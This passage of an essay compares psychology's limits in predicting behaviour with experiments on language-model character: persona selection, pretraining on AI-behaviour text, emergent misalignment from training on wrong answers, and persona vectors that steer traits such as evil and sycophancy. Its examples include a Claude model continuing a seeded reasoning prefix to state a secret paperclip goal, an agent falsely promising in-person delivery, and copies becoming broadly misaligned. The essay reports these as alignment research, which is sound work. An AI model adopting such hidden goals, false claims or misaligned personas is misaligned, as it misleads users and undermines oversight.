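The figures usually quoted come from the second column. By the end of ninth grade, participating students' grades averaged 1.64 and their controls' averaged 1.36. This is a standardised difference of 0.30, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15, which is somewhat below the 0.21 typical of effects in social psychology. Both groups' grades had fallen since eighth grade, so the programme slowed a decline.

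The first column is more reliable because it keeps students in the groups they were randomly assigned to. It shows a fairly convincing effect on grades at the end of eighth grade, and the share of standardised tests that students passed also rose. A year later, the estimated effect on grades was almost as large, but chance could more easily explain it. Of the six outcomes tested at that point, only homework time still differed at p < 0.05 among all 264 students. The effect on grades may well have lasted, but the trial was too small to establish this.

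The researchers estimated that 40% of the programme's effect on ninth-grade grades came through changes in students' "possible selves", the futures that students expected or feared and what they were doing about them. In their model, these changes accounted for 0.036 of a total standardised effect of 0.090. The other 0.054 came through fewer absences, which the researchers modelled as a direct effect of the programme, not as a result of any measured change in identity.

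A defender of the theory can answer that the measure of identity was incomplete. The researchers had no scale for how students interpreted difficulty, so changes in that interpretation could account for some of the unexplained effect. So could the attention students got from spending two periods a week in a small group with two adults who wanted to hear about their futures. The control group took its ordinary elective, so the trial can't separate the effect of the identity exercises from the effect of that attention.

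### Fidelity in place of a control group

In later studies, ordinary teachers delivered the programme, under the name Pathways-to-Success. Horowitz and colleagues gave two days of training to all the eighth-grade teachers in two schools, with 211 students. Oyserman and colleagues then followed 1,142 eighth graders in ten high-poverty Chicago schools, where teachers who were good at delivering the programme trained others to do so.

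In the Chicago study, researchers tested whether students did better when teachers delivered the programme with more fidelity, meaning closer to how its designers intended. They did not compare the programme with ordinary schooling. They scored fidelity from 472 classroom videos and student surveys, averaging five components: how many sessions took place on schedule, how closely the teacher followed the manual, how well she taught, how the students responded, and how confident they were about the main messages.

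Students who experienced higher fidelity had higher identity-based motivation scores at the end of the year, and students with higher scores had better grades and failed fewer courses. The researchers estimated that raising fidelity from 60%, their minimum for a fair test, to 80%, about the most one can expect in practice, would improve academic outcomes by half a standard deviation through its effect on identity-based motivation.

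This would be strong evidence if the researchers had assigned fidelity at random, but fidelity depended partly on the students. A class that pays attention and likes its teacher will raise the fidelity score, and would probably get better grades in any programme. The researchers adjusted for seventh-grade results, which removes some of this problem, but that adjustment doesn't account for students who became more interested in school over the summer.

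Another doubt is whether the motivation score measures identity. A computer program produced one component by scoring students' descriptions of their possible selves and plans, after learning which descriptions go with better grades. Such a score will probably predict grades whether or not it measures identity. For example, it might be higher for students who write well.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the statistical model. Oyserman and colleagues followed 875 of the Chicago students into ninth grade and analysed their data in two ways. The standardised path from identity-based motivation to eighth-grade outcomes was 0.44 in one model and 0.07 in the other, which handled measurement error differently and scored the students' descriptions in a new way. Both paths were statistically significant, so the evidence for the effect's direction is stronger than the evidence for its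 size. In the second model, the path from eighth-grade to ninth-grade outcomes was 0.50, so motivation had an indirect effect on ninth-grade outcomes of about 0.07 × 0.50, or 0.04. Fidelity had no direct effect on ninth-grade outcomes.

Oyserman is an author of all these school studies, but the 2025 paper also cites work by other teams. Florea and Negru-Subtirica found that the programme changed what students believed about difficulty, and others found effects on whether students could imagine themselves as engineers or scientists. These replications are useful, but they concern beliefs and self-descriptions, and it is more doubtful that changing these changes behaviour.

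A larger randomised trial looks feasible. According to the preprint *Teachers can do it with support*, 116 schools in four states have used the programme at least once. If an independent team ran the trial and gave the control group an equally engaging course without the identity exercises, we would learn much more about the theory than we can from fidelity scores.

### Voters and values

Two better-known lines of research also tried to change behaviour through identity, and both weakened when researchers repeated them on more people.

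In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that a small change in wording could get people to vote. Before an election, they asked some people how important it was to them "to be a voter" and others how important it was "to vote". In one experiment, during a New Jersey governor's election, turnout was about 90% with the noun and 79% with the verb. Alan Gerber and colleagues later tested both wordings on thousands of people before primary elections in 2014 and found no difference in turnout.

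Bryan's group objected that a primary attracts too little interest to make being a voter seem appealing. The objection is sensible and resembles dynamic construction, but they made it after seeing the result. Gerber's group tried again in the 2016 presidential election and still found no effect. Bryan and others later reanalysed the 2014 data and argued that it supported the original finding, so the dispute continues. An effect of 11 percentage points in most elections now seems very unlikely.

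In self-affirmation exercises, students write briefly about values that matter to them. Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues reported in 2006 that this raised the grades of Black seventh graders, and a later large trial in another school district also found benefits. Paul Hanselman and colleagues repeated the later trial in the same district, with the same procedures and new students. They found no benefit and could rule out one larger than 0.10 standard deviations. They tested the leading theories about when self-affirmation works, and none could explain why the two trials differed. An unexplained difference like this makes prediction harder than a small effect would.

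Identity exercises may still affect other outcomes. In *A Replicable Identity-Based Intervention Reduces the Black-White Suspension Gap at Scale*, Borman, Pyne and colleagues report two randomised trials with over 2,000 seventh graders in which a brief exercise narrowed the gap in suspensions between Black and white students.

None of these studies tests Oyserman's theory. The voter wording brings an identity to mind, but it gives people no plan and doesn't change how they interpret difficulty. Self-affirmation directs students' attention to whatever they value, which may have nothing to do with school, whereas Oyserman's programme tries to connect school to who they are. But the failures count against a more general idea that all three share, that a brief reminder of identity reliably changes what people do.

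### Writing a character for the Assistant

Dynamic construction has a fairly close counterpart in language models, which can also produce very different characters in different contexts. *The persona selection model* gives an example from Claude Opus 4. Researchers asked it how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning for it, including words about not revealing a secret goal. The model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded this goal, and conclude that the network drew on the AI characters in its training text. In another case, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

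If a model fills gaps in the Assistant's character from whatever it has read, developers can try to fill them first. In the Pangolin experiment of 2023 and the later one on type hints, researchers did this using only statements. The new behaviour depended on a cue in both experiments: the model had to be answering as Pangolin in the first, and in the second it needed some sign that it was being evaluated. The researchers knew the cue because they had written it into the statements. This gave them a large advantage over a psychologist, who has to guess which identity a classroom will bring to mind.

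Those experiments added one habit to a trained model. In early 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining text about AI in general affects a model's character. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

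This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled which documents the models received. The effect is far larger than anything in the school studies, though the models received a great many documents and the students attended about a dozen sessions. It is less clear that a self-concept was responsible, because a story about an AI that admits a mistake both describes a kind of character and gives an example of what to write after a mistake.

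In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the values and character the company hopes Claude will have and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, partly because it worries about what a rule would teach the model about itself. If a developer trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this would not help the person, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Here Anthropic is applying the training rule described earlier to the choice of training data.

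The constitution also calls for Claude to have a settled sense of identity and to own its mistakes without excessive anxiety. This resembles interpretation of difficulty, and there is some evidence that how a character responds to difficulty affects its performance. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning and decisions seemed to be worse when it did. But being stuck could have caused both, and we would have to change how the character responds to failure to find out whether that improves its play.

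We can't tell from Claude's behaviour how much the constitution's description of Claude's character contributes to it, because Anthropic uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including text that helps Claude understand it and examples of replies that follow it. Claude's agreement with the document is even weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that training shaped this agreement and says it doesn't treat the agreement as strong evidence that the company got things right.

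Researchers can study this kind of training more easily in open models. In late 2025, Sharan Maiya and colleagues published a method for character training, which they tested on three models with 11 characters, including a humorous one and a malevolent one. They first trained each model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, then trained it on introspective text it had written in that character, such as reflections on itself. These characters withstood prompts designed to break them better than characters created by a system prompt or by steering. The training changed the models more substantially than the persona prompts that altered questionnaire answers but hardly affected behaviour. However, a character that withstands adversarial prompts may not survive further training, which changes the network itself.

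### Does the description add anything to the examples?

Researchers could separate the effect of a description from the effect of the examples that usually come with it by training four copies of one model differently. They would train one on a description of an honest Assistant, one on examples of honest replies, one on both, and one on unrelated text of the same length. They would then test all four for honesty in situations that neither the description nor the examples covered.

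Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copies tell an awkward truth in these situations at the following rates:

| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 40% | 70% |
| Description | 45% | 85% |

The description adds 5 percentage points by itself and 15 on top of the examples. The model may behave more honestly because it has learned that it is honest, but reading so much about honesty could have the same effect whoever the text is about. To test this, a fifth copy could learn from the same examples and the same description, except that the description would be about a different assistant with another name. If this copy told the truth 80% of the time, only 5 of the 15 points would depend on the description being about the Assistant itself.

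A more revealing experiment would keep the examples the same and vary the explanation. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same replies recommending professional help. In separate documents, they would tell one copy that the Assistant gives this advice because it cares about people, and the other that it does so to avoid blame. They would then test both on cases where the two motives lead to different behaviour. For example, a user might say she has already seen a doctor and wants help understanding what he told her. A caring assistant would help her, while one that wanted to avoid blame would send her back to the doctor. If the copies behaved differently, the examples alone couldn't be the reason.

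This experiment would also help with replies that are ambiguous about character, such as the insecure code, where the training rule is weakest. If a description reliably determines which of the possible characters a model takes on, developers could predict before training which way its behaviour will change.

Researchers could use the same copies to test whether the effect lasts. They would train all of them further on ordinary tasks, such as programming, and repeat the tests. They could then reward some of them for small lies that help complete a task. A model that has learned only a way of talking about honesty might quickly become dishonest when lying is rewarded. If the description changes more than how a model talks about honesty, the copy that received it should keep telling the truth for longer than the copy that learned from examples alone, even if the two were equally honest at first.

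## Why has prediction in psychology stayed modest, and what kinds of theory has it produced?

Psychologists cannot run experiments like these on people. They cannot, for example, make four copies of a child, raise each on a different account of who she is, and compare how honest they are at thirty. These limits explain part of psychology's modest record in prediction. Other difficulties come from human behaviour itself and would remain even if researchers could run any experiment.

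In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave 20 reasons why the human mind is hard to study scientifically. He also believed that psychologists made matters worse by the way they tested their theories.

### What researchers can't do to people

A correlation between two noisy measures is lower than the correlation between the things they measure. If ρ is the correlation between the things themselves, the observed correlation is

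$$r = \rho\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose a trait correlates at 0.50 with how people tend to behave. The questionnaire measures the trait with a reliability of 0.80, and a single act measures the tendency with a reliability of 0.30. The observed correlation between questionnaire scores and single acts would then be about 0.24, in the middle of Mischel's range. A perfect questionnaire would raise it only to 0.27, because most of the loss comes from observing only one act.

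Observing more acts would recover much of the loss, but it takes a lot of work. Researchers would need 200 observations to learn how one child behaves in 20 kinds of situation, ten for each kind.

Psychologists also observe each life only once. If a woman turns down a bribe, we can't put her back in the same situation to see whether she would refuse 99 times in 100 or 51. Identical twins are the closest substitute for a repeat. According to a figure Meehl cites, when one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other has it in only a little over half of cases, so something besides genes must matter. Yet researchers who compared the ill twins with the healthy ones on factors such as birth order and childhood illness found little difference. Meehl suggested that there may be no large difference to find. A series of small accidents may change the course of a life, such as whether a man gets on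 with the eye doctor he sees when he is afraid of going blind. Because each person lives only once, it is hard to tell the effect of such accidents from that of a cause nobody measured.

Researchers also can't assign people a character at random. Conscientious people live longer, but they may also differ from others in income, schooling and upbringing. Researchers can adjust their figures for social class, but Meehl thought "controlling" for class was a loose term for this, since they don't set a person's class the way an experimenter sets the temperature of an animal's box. A general measure of class misses much of what mattered in a particular childhood, and often nobody knows which of two variables affected the other.

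The experiments that would settle such questions would often be unethical. Meehl, for example, asks whether some kind of family life could make anyone at all manic-depressive. The interventions researchers can ethically use are mostly mild, such as paying someone a dollar to sign a petition or holding a dozen sessions at school.

### How much can psychologists change a trait?

Psychotherapy usually lasts longer than these interventions, and it does seem to change traits. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) combined 207 studies of interventions, most of them clinical. Trait scores changed by about d = 0.37 over an average of 24 weeks, and the changes persisted at follow-up. According to *Personality Change*, a textbook chapter, people mainly became more emotionally stable and more extraverted.

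This is good evidence that adults' traits can change, but the change is moderate. If emotional stability follows a bell curve, someone more stable than 20% of people would end up more stable than about 32%.

The studies tracked scores on trait measures, so we don't know how much people's behaviour changed. People also tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. That can't easily explain the whole effect, because true experiments found the effect too. However, the textbook chapter cites another review in which being in therapy was associated with higher neuroticism and lower conscientiousness. Whatever led people to therapy may explain this association, but the two reviews are still hard to reconcile.

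The type of therapy made little difference to how much traits changed. Traits changed most in patients with anxiety disorders and least in patients being treated for substance use. Clinicians may find it reassuring that many therapies work about equally well, but theorists can't tell from this which ingredient of therapy changes the trait.

In a summary for clinical psychologists, Roberts suggests that trait change may be how therapy achieves lasting results, although few therapists set out to change traits. He cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which changes in neuroticism explained why people treated for depression did not relapse. But therapy can also change moods, habits and relationships, any of which could have prevented a relapse.

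### Difficulties in the subject itself

Most acts have many causes, and the more causes there are, the less we can predict from any one of them. Meehl thought the number of causes would matter much less if each had a small effect and acted independently, like the errors that scatter shots around a target. But in people, many causes have substantial effects and influence one another.

He also borrowed the chemist Irving Langmuir's distinction between systems where small differences cancel out, as errors do when we measure a table many times, and systems where they grow, as when a slight shift in a balanced object sets off an avalanche. Aggregation relies on cancelling, so it works well for predicting how talkative someone is over a month, but not whether she meets her future husband at a particular party. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* argues that researchers need to work out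 the theoretical limits on accuracy in complex social systems. Until they do, we can't say whether a correlation of 0.30 is a poor result or close to the best possible.

What people do also depends on how they understand their situation. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, imagines an experimenter who tries to make students anxious by telling them, falsely, that they failed an exam. A student who usually gets As may disbelieve it or get angry, while one who often fails may hardly care. The experimenter tells both students the same thing, but it means something different to each of them. Psychologists have no agreed way of classifying situations that would let them predict which students will react alike.

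The same behaviour can also have different causes in different people. Meehl's example is social introversion, which may come from a readiness to feel anxious, a weak need for company, or several other sources. If two men stay at home on Saturday, one because parties frighten him and the other because they bore him, they may get the same introversion score. But treating anxiety would make only the first man more likely to go to parties.

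Correlations vary because the mix of causes varies. Meehl imagines a test score that correlates with social class at 0.50 among pupils in Duluth, Minnesota, and at 0.34 among Mexican American pupils in Tucson, Arizona. No theory in psychology predicts how much the correlation should differ between the two groups, so nobody can tell whether the second result supports the first or contradicts it.

### Why correct predictions counted for so little

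Most psychological theories predict only the direction of a difference, such as that extraverts will score higher than introverts on some measure. Researchers then check whether the difference is statistically significant. Meehl pointed out in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that even a worthless theory passes this test more easily as research improves.

This happens because, in psychology, almost everything correlates at least slightly with almost everything else. Meehl and David Lykken analysed a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors had answered about their families, hobbies and plans. Of the 990 possible pairs of 45 variables, 92% had a statistically significant relation. For example, 67% of the Lutherans in one synod played an instrument or sang, compared with 58% in another. With so many students, most of these differences were real, and an inventive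 person could find a theory to fit many of them. Meehl called this background of real correlations the "crud factor".

If no difference is exactly zero, a theory with no truth in it will still predict the right direction half the time. Small or careless studies may miss the difference, but large and careful ones will find it, so the theory's success rate rises towards 50% as studies improve.

Meehl worked out the rate for a typical study. He assumed that two arbitrarily chosen measures correlate at 0.30, and that researchers compare the people in the top half on one measure with those in the bottom half, with 37 in each group. The top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom half 0.8 below it, so on the other measure the groups should differ by

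$$1.6 \times 0.30 = 0.48 \text{ standard deviations}$$

A study of this size would find a significant difference about 64% of the time. Half of these differences would be in the predicted direction, so the worthless theory would succeed about one time in three.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 0.30, and Meehl admitted that nobody knew the true average. If the average were 0.10, the theory would succeed only about 9% of the time in a study this small, though still nearly half the time in a very large one. With perfect data, a true theory would always predict the right direction and a worthless one would do so half the time, so a correct prediction at most doubles the odds in the theory's favour. That would raise a theory's chance of being true from 10% to about 18%.

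Physicists more often predict a specific value, so better measurement makes their tests harder to pass. If an instrument can narrow a result to a hundredth of its plausible range, a worthless theory has roughly a 1% chance of predicting it. Meehl illustrates the difference with weather forecasts. Nobody would admire a theory for predicting that it will rain at some point in April, or that April will be wetter than May. We would take the theory seriously if it correctly predicted which seven days would be wet and how many inches would fall on each.

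This argument applies less to randomised experiments. By 1990, Meehl was applying it only to correlational research and to experiments whose conclusions depend on a difference between kinds of people. It therefore largely doesn't apply to the study that paid people to sign a petition, but it does apply to Soto's replications of links between traits and life outcomes. His success rate of 87% is good evidence that most of the links exist, but little evidence for or against any theory of why they exist. Of the significant associations in language models, 52% matched human studies in direction, which is about the share that Meehl's worthless theory would predict correctly.

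Failed predictions also count for less than they seem to. To derive an observation O from a theory T, researchers need auxiliary assumptions A, such as that a questionnaire measures what it should, and conditions C, such as that the assistants followed their instructions. The derivation has the form

$$(T \text{ and } A \text{ and } C) \Rightarrow O$$

If O doesn't occur, we can conclude only that at least one of T, A and C is false. The experimenter who lied about exam results might be testing a theory about how stress affects people's need for company. He would be assuming that the lie makes students anxious, and that the stories they tell about pictures reveal their need for company. Meehl thought such assumptions were arguably as doubtful as the theory itself. If a test depends on four of them, each independently 80% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

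Greenwald's weaker kind of failure, where a theory's defenders can blame the procedure, is an example of this. Physicists need auxiliary assumptions too, but theirs often come from well-tested theory. For example, much of the physics that explains how a particle accelerator works is also what researchers use the accelerator to study.

A theory can last a long time when neither successful nor failed predictions change its standing much. Meehl observed that psychologists seldom refute such theories and more often get bored with them. In the 1960s, many psychologists studied the "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers from that decade and concluded that psychologists still did not know whether real groups take more or less risk than individuals.

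### Fitting old data and forecasting new data

Psychologists often write that one thing "predicts" another when they mean that a formula fits data they have already collected. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, explain how misleading this can be. Researchers choose the formula's weights to suit the people in the sample, including their accidental features, which is called overfitting. In one of the paper's examples, with 20 weak predictors and 50 people, the formula appears to explain 45% of the variation in the outcome. The true figure in the population is 7%, and the fitted formula would explain only 2% in new people. The problem nearly vanishes with 200 people and five strong predictors, where the formula explains 32% in the sample and 30% in new people.

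Researchers can also overfit through choices they make before fitting a model. In a survey that Yarkoni and Westfall cite, 56% of psychologists admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data, and 46% to selectively reporting studies that "worked". *Putting Psychology to the Test* complains that psychologists rarely discover their mistakes from their data. They can misunderstand significance tests for a whole career without noticing, whereas an engineer who gets the calculations wrong may see a bridge fall down.

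The basic remedy is to fit a formula on some cases and test it on others, as Mukherjee and colleagues did with their language models. Yarkoni and Westfall also argue that psychologists must often choose between explaining and predicting. A simple but unrealistic model can predict better than a more realistic one with more quantities to estimate, because each estimate adds some error. Any accurate model of human behaviour may also be too complex for people to understand. Yarkoni and Westfall would often prioritise prediction, and they expect better explanations to follow in the long run.

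This is good advice for forecasting what people will do if nothing changes, but it helps less with changing what they do. The number of books in a home might predict children's grades well in families outside the original sample, but if books mostly reflect the parents' education, giving every family a hundred books would have little effect on grades. Testing the formula on more families from the same population wouldn't reveal this.

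### How much does a theory commit itself to?

Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, blame some of psychology's failed replications on theories that don't clearly imply the predictions people test. Their example, which combines several real theories, is that bodily sensations bring related concepts to mind and so influence judgement. Studies reported that holding hot coffee makes another person seem warmer, and that turning a roll of kitchen paper clockwise makes people more open to new experiences, but neither finding held up in replication attempts. The theory implies only that some sensations will influence some judgements, so its supporters can conclude that these were the wrong ones and test others.

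Oberauer and Lewandowsky call this discovery-oriented research, and contrast it with theory-testing research, where the theory implies that a particular effect must occur. In their numerical example, shown in the table, each study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The theory starts with a 50% chance of being true.

| | Discovery-oriented | Theory-testing |
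|---|---|---|
| Real effects among 100 tested | 6 | 60 |
| Real effects detected | 5 | 48 |
| False alarms | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that the theory is true after one failed test | 48% | 20% |

About half of the positive findings in discovery-oriented research are false, and failing to find an effect barely counts against the theory. One example, to some extent, is the defence of the voter-wording research, which was that a primary election was the wrong place to look for the effect.

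Oberauer and Lewandowsky accept discovery-oriented research, since astronomers search for planets around other stars in much the same way. They object when researchers try many possibilities once each and treat every significant result as established. They recommend writing theories as computational models, so that definite predictions follow by calculation.

*The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) says that Meehl's 1978 verdict still holds, mostly because good psychological theories are hard to develop. Psychology has few findings robust enough to rule theories out, its measures may not capture the intended concepts, and causes are difficult to establish.

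Some psychologists have defended the field. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answered Meehl's paradox with a "good-enough principle", under which researchers say beforehand how close a result must come to the prediction to count as a success, so a trivial difference in the right direction would no longer be enough. Meehl exempted practical forecasting from his criticism, such as whether a sign on an inkblot test predicts suicide, because it needs no theory. He also named five traditions he expected to last, including psychological testing, behaviour genetics and behaviour modification, whose practical power he called remarkable. These are good reasons to value psychology's tools, but they don't answer most of the criticism of its explanations.

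### Four kinds of theory

How well psychology has done depends partly on what we want a theory for. Suppose a manager wants to understand why some of her staff arrive late. A taxonomy gives her terms for describing them, such as "low in conscientiousness". A statistical predictor lets her rank them by how often they are likely to be late.

A process model derives the lateness from its parts. If a man thinks every journey will take three quarters of the time it takes, he will be 5 minutes late after a 20-minute journey and 15 minutes late after a 60-minute one. An intervention model predicts what would happen if the manager did something, such as paying a bonus for punctuality.

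None of these guarantees the others. A questionnaire could rank the staff perfectly without showing whether a bonus would help. The process model could be correct but useless for forecasting if nobody knew how long the man expected his journeys to take.

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in *"How Does It Work?" versus "What Are the Laws?"* (2000) that what psychologists call laws are mostly effects, which themselves need explaining. Saying that a woman let strangers go through her cupboards because of the foot-in-the-door effect only names what happened. For Cummins, an explanation is a process model that shows how simpler abilities combine to produce a more complex one. "She is late because she is unconscientious" is open to a similar objection, although it also implies that she will probably be careless in other ways.

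James Woodward, also a philosopher, argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation should let us say what would have happened if things had been different. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and a proper intervention affects Y only through X. By this standard, the experimenters who paid people a dollar intervened properly on payment but not on self-concept. Therapy isn't a proper intervention on neuroticism either, because it changes so much else. Psychologists therefore know more about the effects of their treatments than about the effects of traits.

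The Big Five is a taxonomy of traits, and a questionnaire turns it into a statistical predictor. It includes no mechanism from which anyone could derive a particular act, and it doesn't predict how someone's life would change if she became more conscientious.

An if-then signature is also a description, but of one person. It predicts what she will do in kinds of situation where someone has already observed her. Mischel and Shoda also proposed a process model, in which a situation activates a person's interpretations, expectations, feelings and goals. The model could explain why teasing provokes one child and not another. But to use it to predict what a child will do in a new kind of situation, researchers would first have to measure all of these in that child.

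Self-perception theory is a rough process model that includes discounting as a step. It is also an intervention model, since it implies that paying people for a first favour will make them less likely to do a second. But it contains no quantities, so it can predict only the direction of an effect. Identity-based motivation theory also describes a process and makes claims about intervention, but researchers usually can't measure which identity a situation has brought to mind.

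The table labels each cause of modest prediction as method or subject and gives the main thing it makes difficult. Psychologists could at any time stop relying on directional tests and on testing formulas with old data. The other causes marked "method" are limits on what anyone can do to people.

| Cause | Method or subject | What it makes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy measures | Method | Ranking people accurately |
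| Few observed acts per person | Method | Learning a person's if-then signature |
| No second run of the same life | Method | Telling luck from unmeasured causes |
| No random assignment of character | Method | Finding out what a trait causes |
| Weak or unethical interventions | Method | Producing changes large enough to study |
| Tests that predict only a direction | Method | Telling good theories from worthless ones |
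| Fitting and testing a formula on the same people | Method | Knowing how well it will forecast |
| Many causes, each with a small share | Subject | Predicting a single act from any one of them |
| Small differences that grow over time | Subject | Forecasting the course of a life |
| Acts that depend on how people understand a situation | Subject | Saying which situations are alike |
| Different causes of the same act | Subject | Choosing an intervention from a trait score |
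| Correlations that vary between populations | Subject | Applying a result to a new group |

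## What can be done to a model that cannot be done to a person?

A trained language model is a file of numbers. Researchers can copy the file, train the copies on different data from the same starting point, and read or change what happens inside them as they run. This removes several restrictions that psychologists work under.

Researchers have used this freedom to find directions inside language models that can be used to raise or lower traits such as sycophancy. Some of their results look much stronger than anything in personality psychology. The difference is partly real, because experimenters have far more control over a model than over a person. It is also partly exaggerated, because the studies compare cases that differ much more than ordinary people or ordinary models do.

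### Running the same moment again

Researchers can restore the exact conversation in which a model turned down a bribe and sample new replies to estimate how often it refuses. An estimate from 100 replies is usually within 10 percentage points of the true rate, and one from 1,000 is usually within about 3.

Reruns also reveal how well anyone could possibly predict a single reply. Suppose two models each lie in half of all cases. One lies 10% of the time in half of the situations and 90% of the time in the rest, while the other lies 50% of the time in every situation. Someone who knows these rates can forecast the uneven model's lies with 90% accuracy, but nobody can do better than a coin toss with the even one. If p is the rate of lying in a given situation, the highest correlation that any forecast can have with a single act is

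$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } p \text{ across situations}}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}}$$

This limit is 0.8 for the uneven model and 0 for the even one. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for people. Researchers can measure a model's limit, although it depends partly on the temperature setting.

### Changing one thing

A participant in one version of an experiment remembers it during the next. Psychologists therefore often give each version to different people, but differences between those people make the versions harder to compare. Researchers can give a model each version in a new conversation, changing one sentence and keeping everything else the same.

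Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* on a scale that no psychology laboratory could match. In the first turn of each conversation, the model played one of 275 roles, such as an angel or a demon, and answered one of ten unrelated questions. In the second turn, it received one of 440 harmful requests. Covering every combination takes 1.21 million conversations. Because the same requests followed every role, differences in how often the model complied must have come from the first turn or from chance.

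Researchers still have to decide which features of a situation to vary and which situations count as alike, and activity inside the network may help them decide. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted two models of about 8 billion parameters to show opposite ends of each Big Five trait while answering questions on 30 topics. They recorded which neurons, the individual units of the network, became more active. Topics with similar meanings produced similar patterns, and the largest differences between topics within a trait were about as large as the differences between traits. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of topic, because it uses the largest differences between topics. But it suggests that a network represents extraversion differently depending on the topic.

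### Training the copies differently

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained copies of GPT-4o on different answers to the same questions. They wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained a separate copy on each kind of answer in each subject, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

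They also varied the share of incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice and 75% for code. The change was also easy to reverse. When they trained a misaligned copy on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each, the misalignment almost vanished. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though the copy had become misaligned through code.

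Developers can even make such comparisons from the start of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) varied how much text about well-behaved AI a model was trained on.

In these experiments, researchers assigned the training data, which isn't quite the same as assigning a character. Training on six thousand wrong answers might make a model malicious, careless or sarcastic, or might only make it less likely to check facts. Experiments on the data can show that the wrong answers caused the misalignment, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out what change in the model led to it.

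### How to find a trait inside a network

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues reported that traits such as evil and sycophancy correspond to directions in this space. They called these directions persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and adapts it to OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published many versions saved during its training.

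To find the direction for evil, researchers write some prompts that bring out the trait and others that suppress it. The model answers the same questions under both. Another language model scores each answer for how strongly it shows the intended character and whether it makes sense, and researchers discard the answers that fail. They then average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers, separately for the two kinds of prompt, and subtract:

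$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Because the questions are the same, most of what the two sets of answers share, such as grammar and subject matter, cancels out.

Researchers can use v to steer the model. While it is writing, they add a multiple of v to its activations h:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

A positive a should make the answers more evil and a negative a less so. They can also use v to read the model, by calculating the projection of h on v, which measures how far the activations lie in that direction:

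$$\text{projection} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in evil answers and (1, 1) in harmless ones, v would be the difference, (2, 0). An activation of (1, 4) would have a projection of 1 onto v. Adding half of v would change the activation to (2, 4) and raise its projection to 2.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 unfinished versions of OLMo-3. They found vectors that worked after only 0.22% of pre-training, although humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Vectors from these early versions could still steer the finished assistant, even though post-training had made it harder to push towards evil or sycophancy. Results were similar on a second model, Apertus-8B, except that most of the early vectors for evil had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

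This is good evidence for the persona selection model's claim that characters form in pre-training and that post-training selects among them. It is weaker evidence about individual replies. In one test, a vector for evil raised answers' scores by an average of 11.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale, but the effect varied widely between answers, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points.

### From training data to a changed character

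Persona vectors could also help developers predict the effects of training. Developers would run the original model over the replies in a dataset and calculate their average projection on the sycophancy vector v, then do the same for the model's own replies to the same prompts. If the dataset's replies lie much further towards sycophancy, training on them should make the model more sycophantic. Developers could rank several datasets this way before training on any of them.

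Such a forecast would fix a weakness in the training rule, which requires someone to judge what a reply implies about the Assistant's character. The projection replaces that judgment with a measurement. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, reports that Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow training produces.

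Developers can also use the same direction to try to prevent a change, a method called preventative steering. They add v to the activations while the model trains on suspect data, and stop adding it afterwards. As in Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation prompting, the bad replies are already likely during training, so training needs to alter the network less to produce them.

### The toxic persona

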